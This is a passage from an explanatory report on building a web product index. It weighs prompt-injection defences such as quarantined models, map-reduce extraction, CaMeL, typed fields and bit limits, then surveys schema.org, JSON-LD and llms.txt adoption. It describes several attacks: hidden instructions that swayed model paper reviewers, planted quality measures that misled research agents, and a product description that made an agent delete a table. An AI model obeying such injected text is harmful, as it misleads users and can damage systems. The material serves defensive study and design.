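An index operator should be careful with all of these numbers. Gray Swan's scenarios involve serious, irreversible actions, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. A model that won't send money because a web page says so might still describe a kettle too favourably, and that injection wouldn't appear in the results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

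The cheapest models matter most for a large index, and Khodayari and colleagues found that small models were the easiest to mislead. That may be changing. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for the kind of quick, repetitive work an index needs.

Where a pipeline puts the page in the prompt can also affect how well the model resists injected instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 resists instructions in web pages and tool results better than its predecessor but is weaker against instructions in text that users paste into their messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all of its main injection tests, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*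 gives developers separate advice about pasted text. A simple pipeline often combines its instructions and the page's text in a single user message. The model then receives the page in the same position as pasted text and may not resist injected instructions as well as it did in the web-page tests.

### Limiting what the output can do

The defences described so far all depend on a program recognising an injection. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead assumed that once a model has read untrusted text, it may do whatever the text says. They looked for system designs in which this can't trigger a harmful action.

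A pipeline can give the model that reads pages no tools, so it can't send messages, fetch other addresses or change files. Engineers call this a quarantined model. (SearchInject instead quarantines the page.) The pipeline can also put only one page in each prompt and accept only fixed types of output, such as a number or an item from a list.

The map-reduce pattern combines all three. Suppose a research agent must search ten product pages for kettles that are in stock, cost under £50 and boil a litre of water in under four minutes.

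1. For each page, the software starts a new call to a quarantined model. The prompt contains the operator's instructions and that one page.
2. The model returns a price, a stock status from a fixed list and a boiling time in seconds. Ordinary code rejects anything else. This is the map step.
3. Code collects the ten rows, removes the kettles that don't qualify and sorts the rest. This is the reduce step.
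4. If a model writes the final answer, it receives the surviving rows and never the pages.

Each row is a function of one page, so r₁ = f(page 1), r₂ = f(page 2) and so on, and the answer is a function g(r₁, …, r₁₀) of the rows. An injected instruction on the tenth page can change r₁₀ but not the other nine rows, even if the model follows every injection it reads.

How much r₁₀ affects the answer depends on g, the calculation after the map step. If the agent reports the median price of the ten kettles, one false price can barely move the answer. If it reports the cheapest kettle, a false price of £1 becomes the answer. An operator can therefore make the same map step safer or riskier by changing g.

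The output types also determine how much information can pass to the next step. A yes-or-no field can pass one bit, and a price in whole pence up to £500 can pass about 16 bits, which is far too little for an instruction in English. A two-sentence summary, however, can carry an entire injected instruction to any model that reads it later. An index that stores free-text summaries therefore loses part of the protection at that field.

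CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, protects agents that need to act as well as read. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal, in which one model plans and uses tools while a quarantined model reads untrusted text. Suppose a customer asks an agent to email their order details to the returns address on the kettle page.

1. The planning model receives only the customer's request. It writes a short program that fetches the page, extracts the returns address and sends the email.
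2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs these steps in order.
3. At the extraction step, a quarantined model reads the page and returns an email address. The planning model never receives the page.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to the address, recording that it came from the page, and keeps the label on anything calculated from it. The order details have labels too, which record who may receive them.
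5. Before sending, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the policy doesn't allow order details to go to an address from a web page, the interpreter blocks the email or asks the customer to approve it.

Steps 1 and 2 prevent the page from adding an action, because the program exists before any model reads the page. Without the labels, however, a false address in the reviews could still cause the agent to send the customer's details to a stranger while carrying out every step as planned.

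With these guarantees in place, CaMeL completed 77% of the agent tasks in the AgentDojo suite, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. Someone also has to write the policies, and customers who get too many approval requests may start accepting them without reading them. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL doesn't stop an attack that only changes the content of a summary, which is one of the main risks for an index.

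A fixed plan suits research agents less well, because they need to decide what to search for next from what they have just read. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack on this stage that contains no instructions. The planted page introduces a made-up measure of quality, which the agent uses to compare products. Across 3,520 simulated research runs, the attacker's product became the top choice in 16% to 28% of reports, and detectors for injected instructions didn't help. Asking the agent to verify what it read reduced the success rate but made the reports less useful. Labelling each piece of evidence with its source kept the reports useful, but an attacker could bypass this by planting the measure on several sites.

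### Correct format, wrong value

Fixed output types stop a model from returning a command where the pipeline expects a price, but the model can still return the wrong price. Keuper's September 2025 study demonstrates this with a task in which the output had a strict format and only its content could be wrong.

Some researchers hid instructions in their papers in case a reviewer used a language model to write the review. To test whether this would work, Keuper had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted in 2024 to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Each model had to fill in a form based on the conference's own, with a summary, lists of strengths and weaknesses, and numerical scores. The overall rating had six permitted values, from strong reject (1) to strong accept (10).

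Keuper ran every review three times: once with the paper alone, once with a short favourable injection and once with an unfavourable one. In the table, any rating of borderline accept or higher counts as an acceptance.

| Model | Ratings that weren't permitted values | Accepted, no injection | Accepted, favourable injection | Accepted, unfavourable injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 94% | 100% | 0% |
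| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 94% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 0% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 7% | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% | 98% | 99% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56% | 14% | 17% | 13% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60% | 12% | 14% | 17% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 70% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

The five models that always gave a permitted rating were also the five that the injections controlled almost completely. Code that checked whether each rating was permitted would have passed all of their ratings. The unfavourable injection is the clearer evidence of this control, because most of these models accepted nearly everything even without an injection. The human reviewers gave positive ratings only 43% of the time.

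Three of the other models barely reacted to the injections, but they often gave a rating of 4, which isn't on the scale. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may make a model easier to manipulate, and Qian and colleagues thought much the same about ranking. An operator who picks a model because it fills in forms reliably could therefore be picking a more vulnerable one.

The injections also had little effect on the summaries, although they did affect the lists of strengths and weaknesses. Someone who checked only the summary against the paper would probably have found nothing wrong.

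The set-up helped the attacker because Keuper placed the injection at the start of the user's message, directly before the paper, and marked neither as untrusted. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might resist such a simple attack. But that resistance would come from the model, and the form would still accept any permitted rating.

The kettle index has the same problem. Its code can reject a price of "best value" or a stock status that isn't on the list, but it would accept a false price of £4, or "in stock" for a kettle that sold out last week. A stricter check that required the price to appear on the page would catch a number the model invented, but not one it copied from a dishonest review.

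### Managed or eliminated

Several organisations now say that prompt injection is a risk to manage and may never go away. David C took this view in his post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Gavish writes that it "is not the kind of technical problem you “solve” and move on". Anthropic was more hopeful in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, but still called the problem "far from" solved.

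In practice, developers manage the risk by combining several imperfect defences. Anthropic's coding agent, for example, has one detector for suspicious incoming text and another for dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. If each missed 10% of attacks independently, 1% would get through, but this could rise to 10% if the same attacks fooled both. An extraction pipeline for an index gains less from combining detectors, because its model takes no actions that a second detector could block.

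In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Willison objects to relying on filters at all. He argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and needs only one success to steal private data. The objection is strong for an agent that can read someone's email, but for an index it depends on who is attacking. By the earlier estimate, ordinary injections would spoil about 30 records in 100 million, and a filter that stopped 99% of those would leave less than one. Willison's argument still holds for a seller determined to get one kettle to the top, who can keep trying until something passes the filter.

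Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can have reliable guarantees against prompt injection while it depends on current language models, but they show that an agent with a narrower job can. Those guarantees come from ordinary code that limits what a misled model can do, so they are consistent with the National Cyber Security Centre's view, where David C's doubts concern the model itself.

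Building an index is among the narrowest of these jobs. The operator wants the same few fields from every page, and the model that extracts them needs neither tools nor access to other pages. The operator can therefore guarantee that the reviewer's passage won't trigger an action or alter another kettle's record during extraction. The guarantee doesn't cover the kettle's own record, because the model has to read the page, including the passage, to fill in the fields.

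## What do publishers declare about their pages, and how much of the web does so?

If the shop declares the kettle's price in a form that ordinary code can read, an index can extract it without a model. Most sites declare something about their pages, but often for other purposes, such as giving messaging apps a picture for link previews.

### Forms of declared metadata

Two of the oldest forms of publisher-declared metadata are the title and the meta description in a page's HTML, which a search engine may show as the heading and snippet of a result. Open Graph tags, which Facebook introduced in 2010, supply the title, description and image for the preview that social networks and messaging apps show when someone shares a link. Publishers write nearly all of this metadata as free text.

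Structured data is more useful to an index because every value has a name. The kettle shop uses JSON-LD, which keeps the values in a separate block, so the shop has two copies of the price and one can go out of date. Microdata, an older format, adds labels to the visible HTML, so a machine usually reads the same price text that a shopper sees.

Search engines use structured data mainly for rich results, which show details such as a price or a star rating beside the link. *Structured data (JSON-LD)*, a guide for web developers on specification.website, claims that AI agents also rely on it as the ground truth for facts they quote, but offers no measurements to support this. Google's documentation on AI features in search says these features need no special schema.org markup, though it advises publishers to make their structured data match the visible text.

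Publishers make some declarations outside the page. A sitemap is a file that lists a site's addresses for crawlers to fetch and, optionally, the date each page last changed. A product feed is a table of products that a shop sends to a shopping service such as Google's Merchant Center. Scholarly publishers deposit records with Crossref, a non-profit that registers permanent identifiers for articles. A typical record gives the title, authors, journal and date, and may include the abstract and references.

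Scholarly metadata of this kind helps a research agent identify a paper, but it rarely describes the findings. Yu and Wang (2026), in *Knows*, point out that schema.org's scholarly vocabulary covers bibliographic facts but not individual claims or the evidence for them. An agent still has to read free text to get a paper's findings.

| Form | Where it is | What it contains | Who mainly reads it |
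|---|---|---|---|
| Title and meta description | The page's HTML | A name and a short summary | Search engines |
| Open Graph tags | The page's HTML | A title, description and image | Social networks and messaging apps |
| schema.org structured data | The page's HTML, usually as JSON-LD | Named values, such as a price, author or date | Search engines |
| Sitemap | A separate file on the site | Page addresses and dates of change | Crawlers |
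| Product feed | A file the shop sends to a shopping service | Product identifiers, prices and stock status | Shopping services |
| Crossref record | Crossref's database | Title, authors, journal, date and references | Libraries and scholarly search tools |
| llms.txt | A separate file on the site | A summary and links with notes | AI agents, in theory |

Publishers also state in machine-readable form what others may do with their pages. For example, they use robots.txt files, and they add tags to ask search engines not to list a page. A well-behaved index respects these statements, but they contain no information about the kettle that could go into its record.

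Some publishers try to set permissions in llms.txt, which is meant for describing a site. Common Crawl found language about permissions or conditions of use in 6.6% of the llms.txt files it studied, although the format has no place for it and no crawler has to obey it. In 32 of the files, the publisher told Common Crawl's crawler not to crawl the site. Common Crawl could check robots.txt on 31 of those sites, and none blocked the crawler from the whole site, although 11 excluded a few sections.

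### How code reads the kettle's JSON-LD

The kettle's block might contain the following, apart from a line that identifies the vocabulary as schema.org:

```json
{
  "@type": "Product",
  "name": "Electric kettle, 1.7 litres",
  "description": "A steel kettle that switches itself off.",
  "sku": "KET-170",
  "offers": {
    "@type": "Offer",
    "price": "40.00",
    "priceCurrency": "GBP",
    "availability": "InStock"
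  }
}
```

The `sku` is the shop's own product code. A conventional parser gets a name, price and stock status from this block in six steps.

1. **Find the block.** The code looks in the HTML for script tags with the type `application/ld+json` and ignores everything else on the page, including the visible reviews.
2. **Parse it.** A standard JSON parser turns the text into named values. If a comma is missing, the parser rejects the block, and the index gets nothing from it.
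3. **Match the type.** The code keeps the object whose type is `Product`. It skips others, such as a description of the shop or of the page's navigation menu. Some publishers put everything in one list, so the code has to search inside it.
4. **Take the named properties.** It copies the product's name, then the price, currency and availability from the offer.
5. **Check each value.** The price must be a positive number below some sensible limit, the currency must be a recognised three-letter code, and the availability must be on schema.org's list. If the shop has put a pound sign in the price field, the code can remove it or reject the value. For the name, it can check little more than the length and the characters.
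6. **Discard the rest.** The description and product code go no further. Neither do customer reviews, which some shops also copy into their structured data.

The resulting record has a name, the number 40.00, the currency code GBP and the status `InStock`. No step uses a language model, and the same block always produces the same record.

As with a model's output, checking the form of a value doesn't show whether it is true. Yu and Wang's format is a structured file that accompanies a research paper. In their tests, their checking program caught every malformed record, such as one with a missing field or a broken reference, but it didn't catch wrong numbers.

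### Why schema.org spread

Machine-readable labels for web pages are almost as old as the web, and most schemes failed. In 1996 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets many of the web's technical standards, published the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS). A PICS label rated a page on numerical scales for things like violence and nudity. Parents could set limits in the browser, which then blocked any page with a higher rating. Publishers could label their own pages, and outside organisations could label them too.

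Microsoft built support for PICS labels into Internet Explorer the same year, but few publishers added them to their pages. Parents therefore had to either block most of the web or allow unlabelled pages and get little protection. Publishers had to do the labelling, gained almost nothing from it, and risked losing visitors if they labelled their pages honestly. The W3C replaced PICS with a newer standard in 2009, which also attracted few publishers.

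Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org in June 2011, and the Russian search company Yandex joined that November, according to PPC Land's *Google and Schema.org finally show how the web uses structured data* (2026). In a 2016 history of the project, Guha, Brickley and Macbeth, who had worked on it at Google and Microsoft, explained that earlier formats had offered publishers many vocabularies but few applications that used the data. Yahoo and Google had begun to reward markup with richer search results a few years before 2011, but they supported different vocabularies, so publishers had to choose one or mark up their pages twice.

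Schema.org gave publishers one vocabulary that all its founders would read, and a visible reward for using it. Its designers made the markup easy to write, even though this meant more work for the programs that read it. Publishers could copy an example from the documentation and change the values, and they could give an author's name as plain text, although a full description of the person was preferred. By 2015, about 31% of pages in a sample of 10 billion had schema.org markup.

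Guha and his co-authors had a stake in the project's success, but later events support their emphasis on rewards. Google used to show questions and answers from a page directly in its search results if the publisher had marked them up, and between 1 million and 10 million domains now use that markup. Google stopped showing these results in May 2026, according to specification.website. If Guha and his co-authors are right, use of the markup should now decline, though this could take a long time because removing old markup is more work than leaving it in place.

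Software probably matters as much as rewards do. According to PPC Land, publishing systems and their plugins automatically generate many of the most common types. A small shop owner may have declared dozens of facts without having heard of schema.org. Rewards also attract abuse, as search engines had already learned when publishers filled the keywords tag with popular search terms.

### Adoption and completeness

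Web Data Commons, a project at the University of Mannheim, has extracted structured data from Common Crawl's archive since 2010. For the October 2024 crawl, Brinkmann (2025) reported structured data on 51.25% of 2.4 billion pages and on 44.12% of 37.4 million sites. In 2010, the project found it on 5.7% of pages.

HTTP Archive, which tests millions of pages for its annual report, the *Web Almanac*, reached a similar result by a different method. It found structured data on 42.5% of mobile pages in 2021 and 45.1% in 2022 (HTTP Archive, 2022). For 2025, it found structured data on 50% of all pages (HTTP Archive, 2025).

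The share of pages with structured data has nearly stopped growing in the Mannheim figures. Brinkmann reported 50.60% for the 2023 crawl, less than a percentage point below the 2024 figure. JSON-LD is still spreading, from about 9.5 million of 34.1 million sites (28%) in 2023 to 11.5 million of 37.4 million (31%) in 2024. But about 30% of the sites with structured data don't use JSON-LD, and most of those rely on Microdata or older formats, so an operator who reads only JSON-LD would miss their data.

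In February 2026, W3Techs (2026), a service that surveys web technologies, found JSON-LD on 52.9% of sites, Open Graph tags on 70.1%, and none of the formats it tracks on 21.6%. The JSON-LD share is too far above the Mannheim figure for 16 months of growth to explain, so the two surveys probably cover different mixes of sites. Differences in site popularity don't explain much of the gap, since in December 2025 W3Techs (2025) found JSON-LD on 52.5% of all sites in its survey and 59.8% of the 10,000 most popular.

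A page can have structured data without declaring anything an index needs. In June 2026 Google and the schema.org community published the first usage figures from Google's own crawl, which give the number of domains using each term as a range (*Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset*, 2026). Twelve of the 958 types in the data appear on more than 10 million domains, and most of those twelve describe the site's structure, such as `WebPage`, `BreadcrumbList` and `SearchAction`. They would identify the kettle page as a web page in the kitchen section of a searchable site, but they wouldn't give the kettle's price.

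Types that describe a page's subject are less common. The table combines PPC Land's account of the May 2026 data with the Mannheim counts.

| Type | Domains in Google's crawl, 2026 | Sites in Web Data Commons, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| `Organization`, `Person` | Over 10 million | – |
| `Product` | 1 million to 10 million | 3.3 million |
| `LocalBusiness` | 1 million to 10 million | 1.5 million |
| `Article` | 1 million to 10 million | – |
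| `NewsArticle` | 100,000 to 1 million | – |
| `JobPosting` | – | 63,000 |
| `ClaimReview`, for fact-checks | 1,000 to 10,000 | – |

At the other end, 485 types appear on fewer than 1,000 domains each. Some are new and others are for small specialist groups, so a low count doesn't always mean the relevant publishers have ignored a type. The 3.3 million sites with product markup are about 9% of sites in the Mannheim crawl, but most sites don't sell anything. Neither source gives the share of shops that declare their products, which is the figure that would matter most to an index of shops.

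It is harder to measure whether a site's markup is complete than whether it has any. Of the sites that mark up products, 60% give a product code in the `sku` property, up from 21% five years earlier. Without an identifier, software can't easily tell whether two shops are selling the same product. Of the sites that mark up local businesses, 77% give a telephone number, but Web Data Commons found map coordinates on only 32% in 2022. These figures are percentages of sites, so they don't show how many of a shop's products have a code.

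More publishers declare basic facts about articles. PPC Land lists the headline, author, publisher and publication date among the properties on more than 10 million domains. Price, availability and brand are each on 1 million to 10 million, as is the `Product` type itself. These ranges are too wide to tell how often a product lacks a price. Of the 4,587 properties in the data, 3,779 are on fewer than 1,000 domains, including most of the detailed medical ones. Someone indexing clinics could therefore tell from the metadata that a page describes a hospital, but could seldom learn much about the treatment it offers.

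Published error rates are scarce. In 2015 Meusel and Paulheim examined Microdata from more than 250 million pages and found enough recurring mistakes to propose rules for repairing them automatically. That work predates the rise of JSON-LD, whose errors can be more serious because one misplaced character can make a whole block unreadable. The site specification.website lists other common mistakes, such as forgetting to update the block when the page changes or running two plugins that declare conflicting types, but gives no rates. An operator could easily count the blocks its parser rejects, but out-of-date values are harder to count because they still parse.

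### The state of llms.txt

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed llms.txt in September 2024. The file is written in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings and links. It starts with the site's name and a short summary, followed by lists of important pages with a note about each. It is meant to reduce the need for models to process the site's HTML.

Estimates of how many sites publish an llms.txt file vary widely. Linehan (2026), in *We Analyzed 137K Sites*, found the file on 28% of 137,210 domains that use the analytics service of Ahrefs, a search-marketing company. She treats this as an upper bound because Ahrefs customers know more than most about search. Among the more than 3 million sites that Originality.ai tracks, the number with the file rose from 4,088 in June 2025 to 36,120 in May 2026, according to PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises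 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests* (2026).

| Survey | Sites checked | Share with llms.txt |
|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai, May 2026 | More than 3 million | At most 1.2% |
| HTTP Archive, 2025 | Its annual sample | About 2% |
| Common Crawl, July 2026 | Mostly a random sample of sites it can fetch | 11.7% |
| Ahrefs, May 2026 | 137,210 domains of its users | 28% |

Common Crawl's sample is the closest of these to the web as a whole, but 68% of the files found in it came from templates rather than a publisher's own decision. The website builder Wix alone accounted for 41%. If the proportion of templates was the same throughout the sample, fewer than 4% of sites had a file that didn't come from a template.

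Many llms.txt files also lack the structure, links or notes that the format is meant to provide. Half have the full structure that Howard proposed, but only a third have a note beside any link, and 23% contain no links. The median file is 737 tokens long, but some are far too long to serve as a quick guide. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* reports that the longest has more than 3.3 million tokens, too many for most models to read at once. About 2.5% of the files only advertise that the domain name is for sale.

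Some misconfigured servers respond to requests for llms.txt as though the file existed, but send something else. Only 52.5% of the successful responses Common Crawl received were text files. Most of the rest were ordinary web pages or copies of robots.txt. A program therefore can't assume that a successful response contains an llms.txt file.

Even a perfect llms.txt file is a limited source of facts. Forrester argues in *llms.txt Was Step One. Here's the Architecture That Comes Next* that a flat list of links can't express relationships, such as this year's kettle replacing last year's. The file is also another copy of the shop's information to keep up to date. Apart from the links, its contents are free text, so code can't check them as it checks a price.

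Linehan found that 97% of about 38,000 valid llms.txt files received no requests in May 2026. The remaining files, on about 1,100 domains, received roughly 22,000 requests. Named AI bots made 19.5% of these requests. Bots that fetch pages for AI search answers made only 1.1%, fewer than tools for studying or scoring llms.txt files. OpenAI's training crawler and Anthropic's coding agent were among the AI tools that requested the files most often. A request doesn't prove that a model used the contents. No AI bot requested an llms.txt file from a site that didn't have one, so these tools apparently don't check for it by default.

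Google's public position on llms.txt shifted over the summer of 2026. In May, Google (2026) announced a guide to its AI search features with a section on common misconceptions. According to Search Engine Journal, Google told site owners in that section they could ignore llms.txt for Google Search. Within days, Google's Chrome team added a check for the file to Lighthouse, a tool that audits websites. Google's John Mueller explained the apparent contradiction by calling the file a "temporary crutch" for AI coding tools that read technical documentation.

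Southern (2026), in *Google's Mueller Says llms.txt Can't Help LLMs Differentiate Sites*, reported that Mueller also argued that AI systems can't use the file to choose between websites, though he saw a narrow role for it once an agent is already on a site. His reasoning fits the kettle example, in which every shop can describe itself as the best and an agent that compared only those descriptions would learn very little. Two days later, Montti (2026), in *Google's Updated Guidance Now Says It's "Fine" To Use LLMs.txt*, reported that Google had made its guidance less discouraging. Google was now willing to tolerate the file but did not promise to use it.

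Version 2 of the llms.txt proposal adds a standard way for a page to link to its own Markdown version, according to *Llms.txt V2 Adds Formal Markdown Linking For AI Agents* (Southern, 2026). As of late October, Atalaya AI's *llms.txt guide* had found no AI search company that says it uses llms.txt to rank or cite pages. The file has spread because website builders can add it with almost no effort, but publishers still don't get the reward that persuaded them to adopt schema.org.

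## Does reading declared metadata keep injected instructions out?

Declared metadata keeps injected instructions out if ordinary code reads it and saves only the typed fields. The six-step parser takes the kettle's price from the shop's JSON-LD block without showing any of the page to a model, so the instructions in the reviewer's passage never reach one. Injected instructions could still reach a model if it reads the block, or if the pipeline stores the shop's description of the kettle and later puts it in a prompt. For each field, an operator needs to know what reads it and what it may contain.

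### What reads the field

If the shop put a sentence addressed to AI systems in the price field, the parser would reject it like any other text that isn't a price, because it doesn't interpret wording. A parameterised query protects a database in much the same way, except that the parser also rejects values of the wrong type.

Code can handle a free-text field just as safely. It can store the description, count its characters or match its words against a search without following any instruction in it. But the instruction stays in the record. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper about agents that work with databases, gives an example in which someone asks an agent to summarise a shop's products. A template inserts a malicious product description from the database into the agent's prompt, and the agent deletes a table. Although the description came from a named database field, the model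 received it as ordinary text.

Marking the description as data doesn't remove the risk of prompt injection, because the model still processes the whole prompt as one sequence, as the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

| What reads the field | Typed field | Free-text field |
|---|---|---|
| Code only | An instruction fails the check, but a false value can pass | An instruction stays in the record without any effect |
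| Code first, then a model | The model receives a number, a date or an item from a list | The model receives the publisher's wording, including any instruction |
| A model, straight from the block | The model may receive an instruction, because no code has checked the value | The model receives the publisher's wording, including any instruction |

The last row matters because a metadata field, such as price, can contain any text the publisher enters until code enforces the field's type.

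Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested how well restricting data types protects against prompt injection in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. In their design, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text and may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and items from a fixed list. A second model, which can take actions, receives those values but not the text.

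One of their tests used WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products, and 500 shopping requests. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. They then inserted an instruction to leave the page into one review of the product each customer wanted. An unprotected agent that read the reviews passed over 31.7% of the products it would otherwise have chosen. In the protected version, the quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supported the product and on its relevance. The shopping agent received the median of each score and the number of reviews. No attacks succeeded against this version, and the agent bought a fully suitable product about as often as before (22.4% of requests, compared with 21.8%).

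The result applies only to reviewers. The protected agent still read the rest of the product page, so a seller could have put an instruction there. Jacob and colleagues also don't count false information as an attack, and they acknowledge that dishonest text could lead the quarantined model to pass on misleading values. Reading the kettle's price from JSON-LD with code is stricter, because no model reads the reviews and they can't influence the price.

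Their third test suggests why operators might be tempted to allow free text again. A software repair agent received each bug's category and location as typed values instead of the user's written report. The attack success rate fell from 98.9% to zero, but the agent fixed only 45.0% of the bugs, compared with 68.3% when it could read the reports. Typed values can fully represent a price, but they may omit details of a problem that are needed to solve it.

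### The kettle page, field by field

Google's *Supported structured data attributes and values*, a guide for shops that list products in its Merchant Center, gives the expected form of most fields on the kettle page. But Schema.org's *Data model* page calls strict conformance unrealistic and says to expect plain text from many publishers where the vocabulary calls for a person, place or organisation. An index that needs typed fields therefore has to enforce the types itself.

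Suppose the index covers kettles that cost up to £500 and records how long each price is valid, up to a year ahead. The table gives a reasonable check for each field and the most information a value can carry if it passes.

| Field | Check | What can still pass | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | A number from 0.01 to 500.00 | A false price | 15.6 bits |
| Currency | One of about 180 three-letter codes | The wrong currency | 7.5 bits |
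| Availability | One of the ten values Google accepts | "In stock" for a kettle that has sold out | 3.3 bits |
| Price end date | A calendar date within the next year | The wrong date | 8.5 bits |
| Web address | A valid address on the shop's own site | An address with a sentence in it | Depends on the length limit |
| Name | A length limit and permitted characters | A short instruction or a false claim | Depends on the length limit |
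| Description | A length limit | An instruction or a false claim | Depends on the length limit |
| Review text | A length limit | A customer's instruction or false claim | Depends on the length limit |

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each answer can halve the number of possibilities, so a field with k allowed values can carry at most log₂(k) bits. For the ten availability values, that is about 3.3 bits. Google maps the ten to four statuses (in stock, out of stock, pre-order and backorder), and an index that stored only those four would reduce the limit to 2 bits.

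*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) applies the same limit in a programming language designed for secure agents. A value from a fixed set of n items gives an attacker at most log₂(n) bits of choice, so a category label can qualify for special treatment but the free-text subject line of an email can't.

The four typed fields of the kettle record carry about 35 bits in total. That is enough to encode roughly seven characters, at about 4.75 bits for each free choice from 26 letters and a space. Those characters would have no effect, because no step in the pipeline converts prices and dates back into letters. A model that later reads the record receives "in stock" or "out of stock", worded by the index's operator. A long list of permitted values could hold a longer coded message, so Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists.

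Small details of a check can change these figures a lot. Google's documentation, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, defines the price end date as a date and time in the standard ISO 8601 format. A time given to the second has 86,400 possible values, which adds about 16 bits. An index can remove those bits by keeping only the day.

Limiting how many bits untrusted text can influence restricts what an attacker can say, but even one bit can do damage. Changing a kettle's listing from "in stock" to "out of stock" takes a single bit, and it can keep a shopper from ever hearing of the kettle. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, an agent design that can accept this kind of risk. A quarantined model answers a yes-or-no question about untrusted text, and the operator's policy may allow the agent to act on the answer because the text has influenced only one bit.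 Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a single run whether an accepted value is harmless or the attacker's.

They also warn that small leaks can add up. Their example is a retry loop in CaMeL, the design that keeps labels on data. The loop sits outside the part that tracks those labels, so each attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and enough attempts can reveal all of it. This is a risk for an agent with access to a customer's account, but not for an index of public kettle prices, which contains no secrets.

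#### Web address

Google asks for a valid URL, but a valid URL can contain many English words, such as the hyphenated product names that shops routinely include. These words don't matter if code only turns the URL into a link, but if a model reads the URL, it is a free-text field. An agent that follows the URL may also reach another page with its own injected instruction.

The shop chooses both the address in the JSON-LD block and the one the crawler fetches, so storing the second instead of the first doesn't solve this. It is safer to give the model a number for each result and have code attach the link after the model answers.

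#### Name

The product name is the hardest field to leave out, because a shopper can't use a list of unnamed kettles. Limiting its length gives little protection. Google's product specification limits a product's identifier to 50 characters, for example, and a name of that length can hold a short instruction. Banning punctuation wouldn't help much either, since an instruction doesn't need it.

A barcode number can sometimes replace the name. Google's documentation lists the barcode property, `gtin`, as text, but requires the correct length and a correct check digit, which code can calculate from the other digits, so the field works like a typed one. An index could use the number to look up the kettle's name in a catalogue it trusts, and ignore the name in the shop's block. It would then depend on the catalogue's owner and on the shop having declared a barcode. The check digit catches typing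 errors, but a dishonest shop could still copy a valid number from a better kettle.

#### Description

An index could discard the description, as the six-step parser does, or keep it for people and never give it to a model. In Willison's two-model design, the planning model could handle the description without reading it. Jacob and colleagues call a value handled this way an opaque variable. In the kettle example, a model could choose products by price and availability, and code could then copy each shop's description onto the shopper's screen. An instruction in the description would look odd to the shopper but would not affect the model's choice.

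If the description goes into a prompt, the pipeline needs all the defences that whole pages need. Verma and Yadav's instructions in meta descriptions sometimes worked, although the claims SearchGEO tested in search snippets rarely did.

#### Review text

Many shops also declare an average rating, so the parser can skip the kettle's reviews and still use customers' opinions of it. A customer can move the average slightly by giving one star or five, but can't add text to it. The average is less informative than the reviews because it leaves out details such as the lid coming loose after a month.

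Some systems already focus on fields that code can check. Google Merchant Center can automatically update a shop's listings from the structured data on its pages, and Google advises shops to declare price, currency, availability and condition to make those updates more accurate. Each of these is a number, a standard code or an item from a fixed list.

### When a model reads the block

Publishers write JSON-LD for parsers, but a pipeline can still give it to a language model as text. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* (February 2026) reported a simple test of this by Mark Williams-Cook, who works in search-engine optimisation.

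In *Schema, LLMs and the Low Bar for “Evidence” in GEO*, Williams-Cook describes a page he published for an imaginary T-shirt company. The visible text gave no address, but a JSON-LD block did. The block was correctly formed JSON, but its vocabulary had an invented web address, and none of its types or properties existed in schema.org. The company's postcode, for instance, was under a property called `featherCode`. When he asked ChatGPT and Perplexity where the company was based, both gave the address.

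The six-step parser would have returned nothing from this block because the block contains no type it recognises. The two chatbots got the address anyway, so they must have read the block, or text taken from it, without relying on schema.org's definitions. Williams-Cook compares the block to oddly punctuated prose. A model that can find an address under a made-up property name can also find an instruction placed there.

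The test can't establish whether chatbots use structured data as schema.org intends. Some marketers took it as proof that they do. Williams-Cook thinks it suggests they don't, but he explains that a system could parse valid structured data, fall back on reading the text when the parser finds nothing, and give the same answer. Perplexity reported finding the address in the page's structured data, but that isn't good evidence of parsing, since a model reading the raw HTML could recognise a JSON-LD block without parsing it.

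A more decisive test would need a new page and a block for which a parser and a plain reader give different answers. When Williams-Cook repeated his question, the chatbot still gave the address but added that the page was a test, because so many people had written about the imaginary company.

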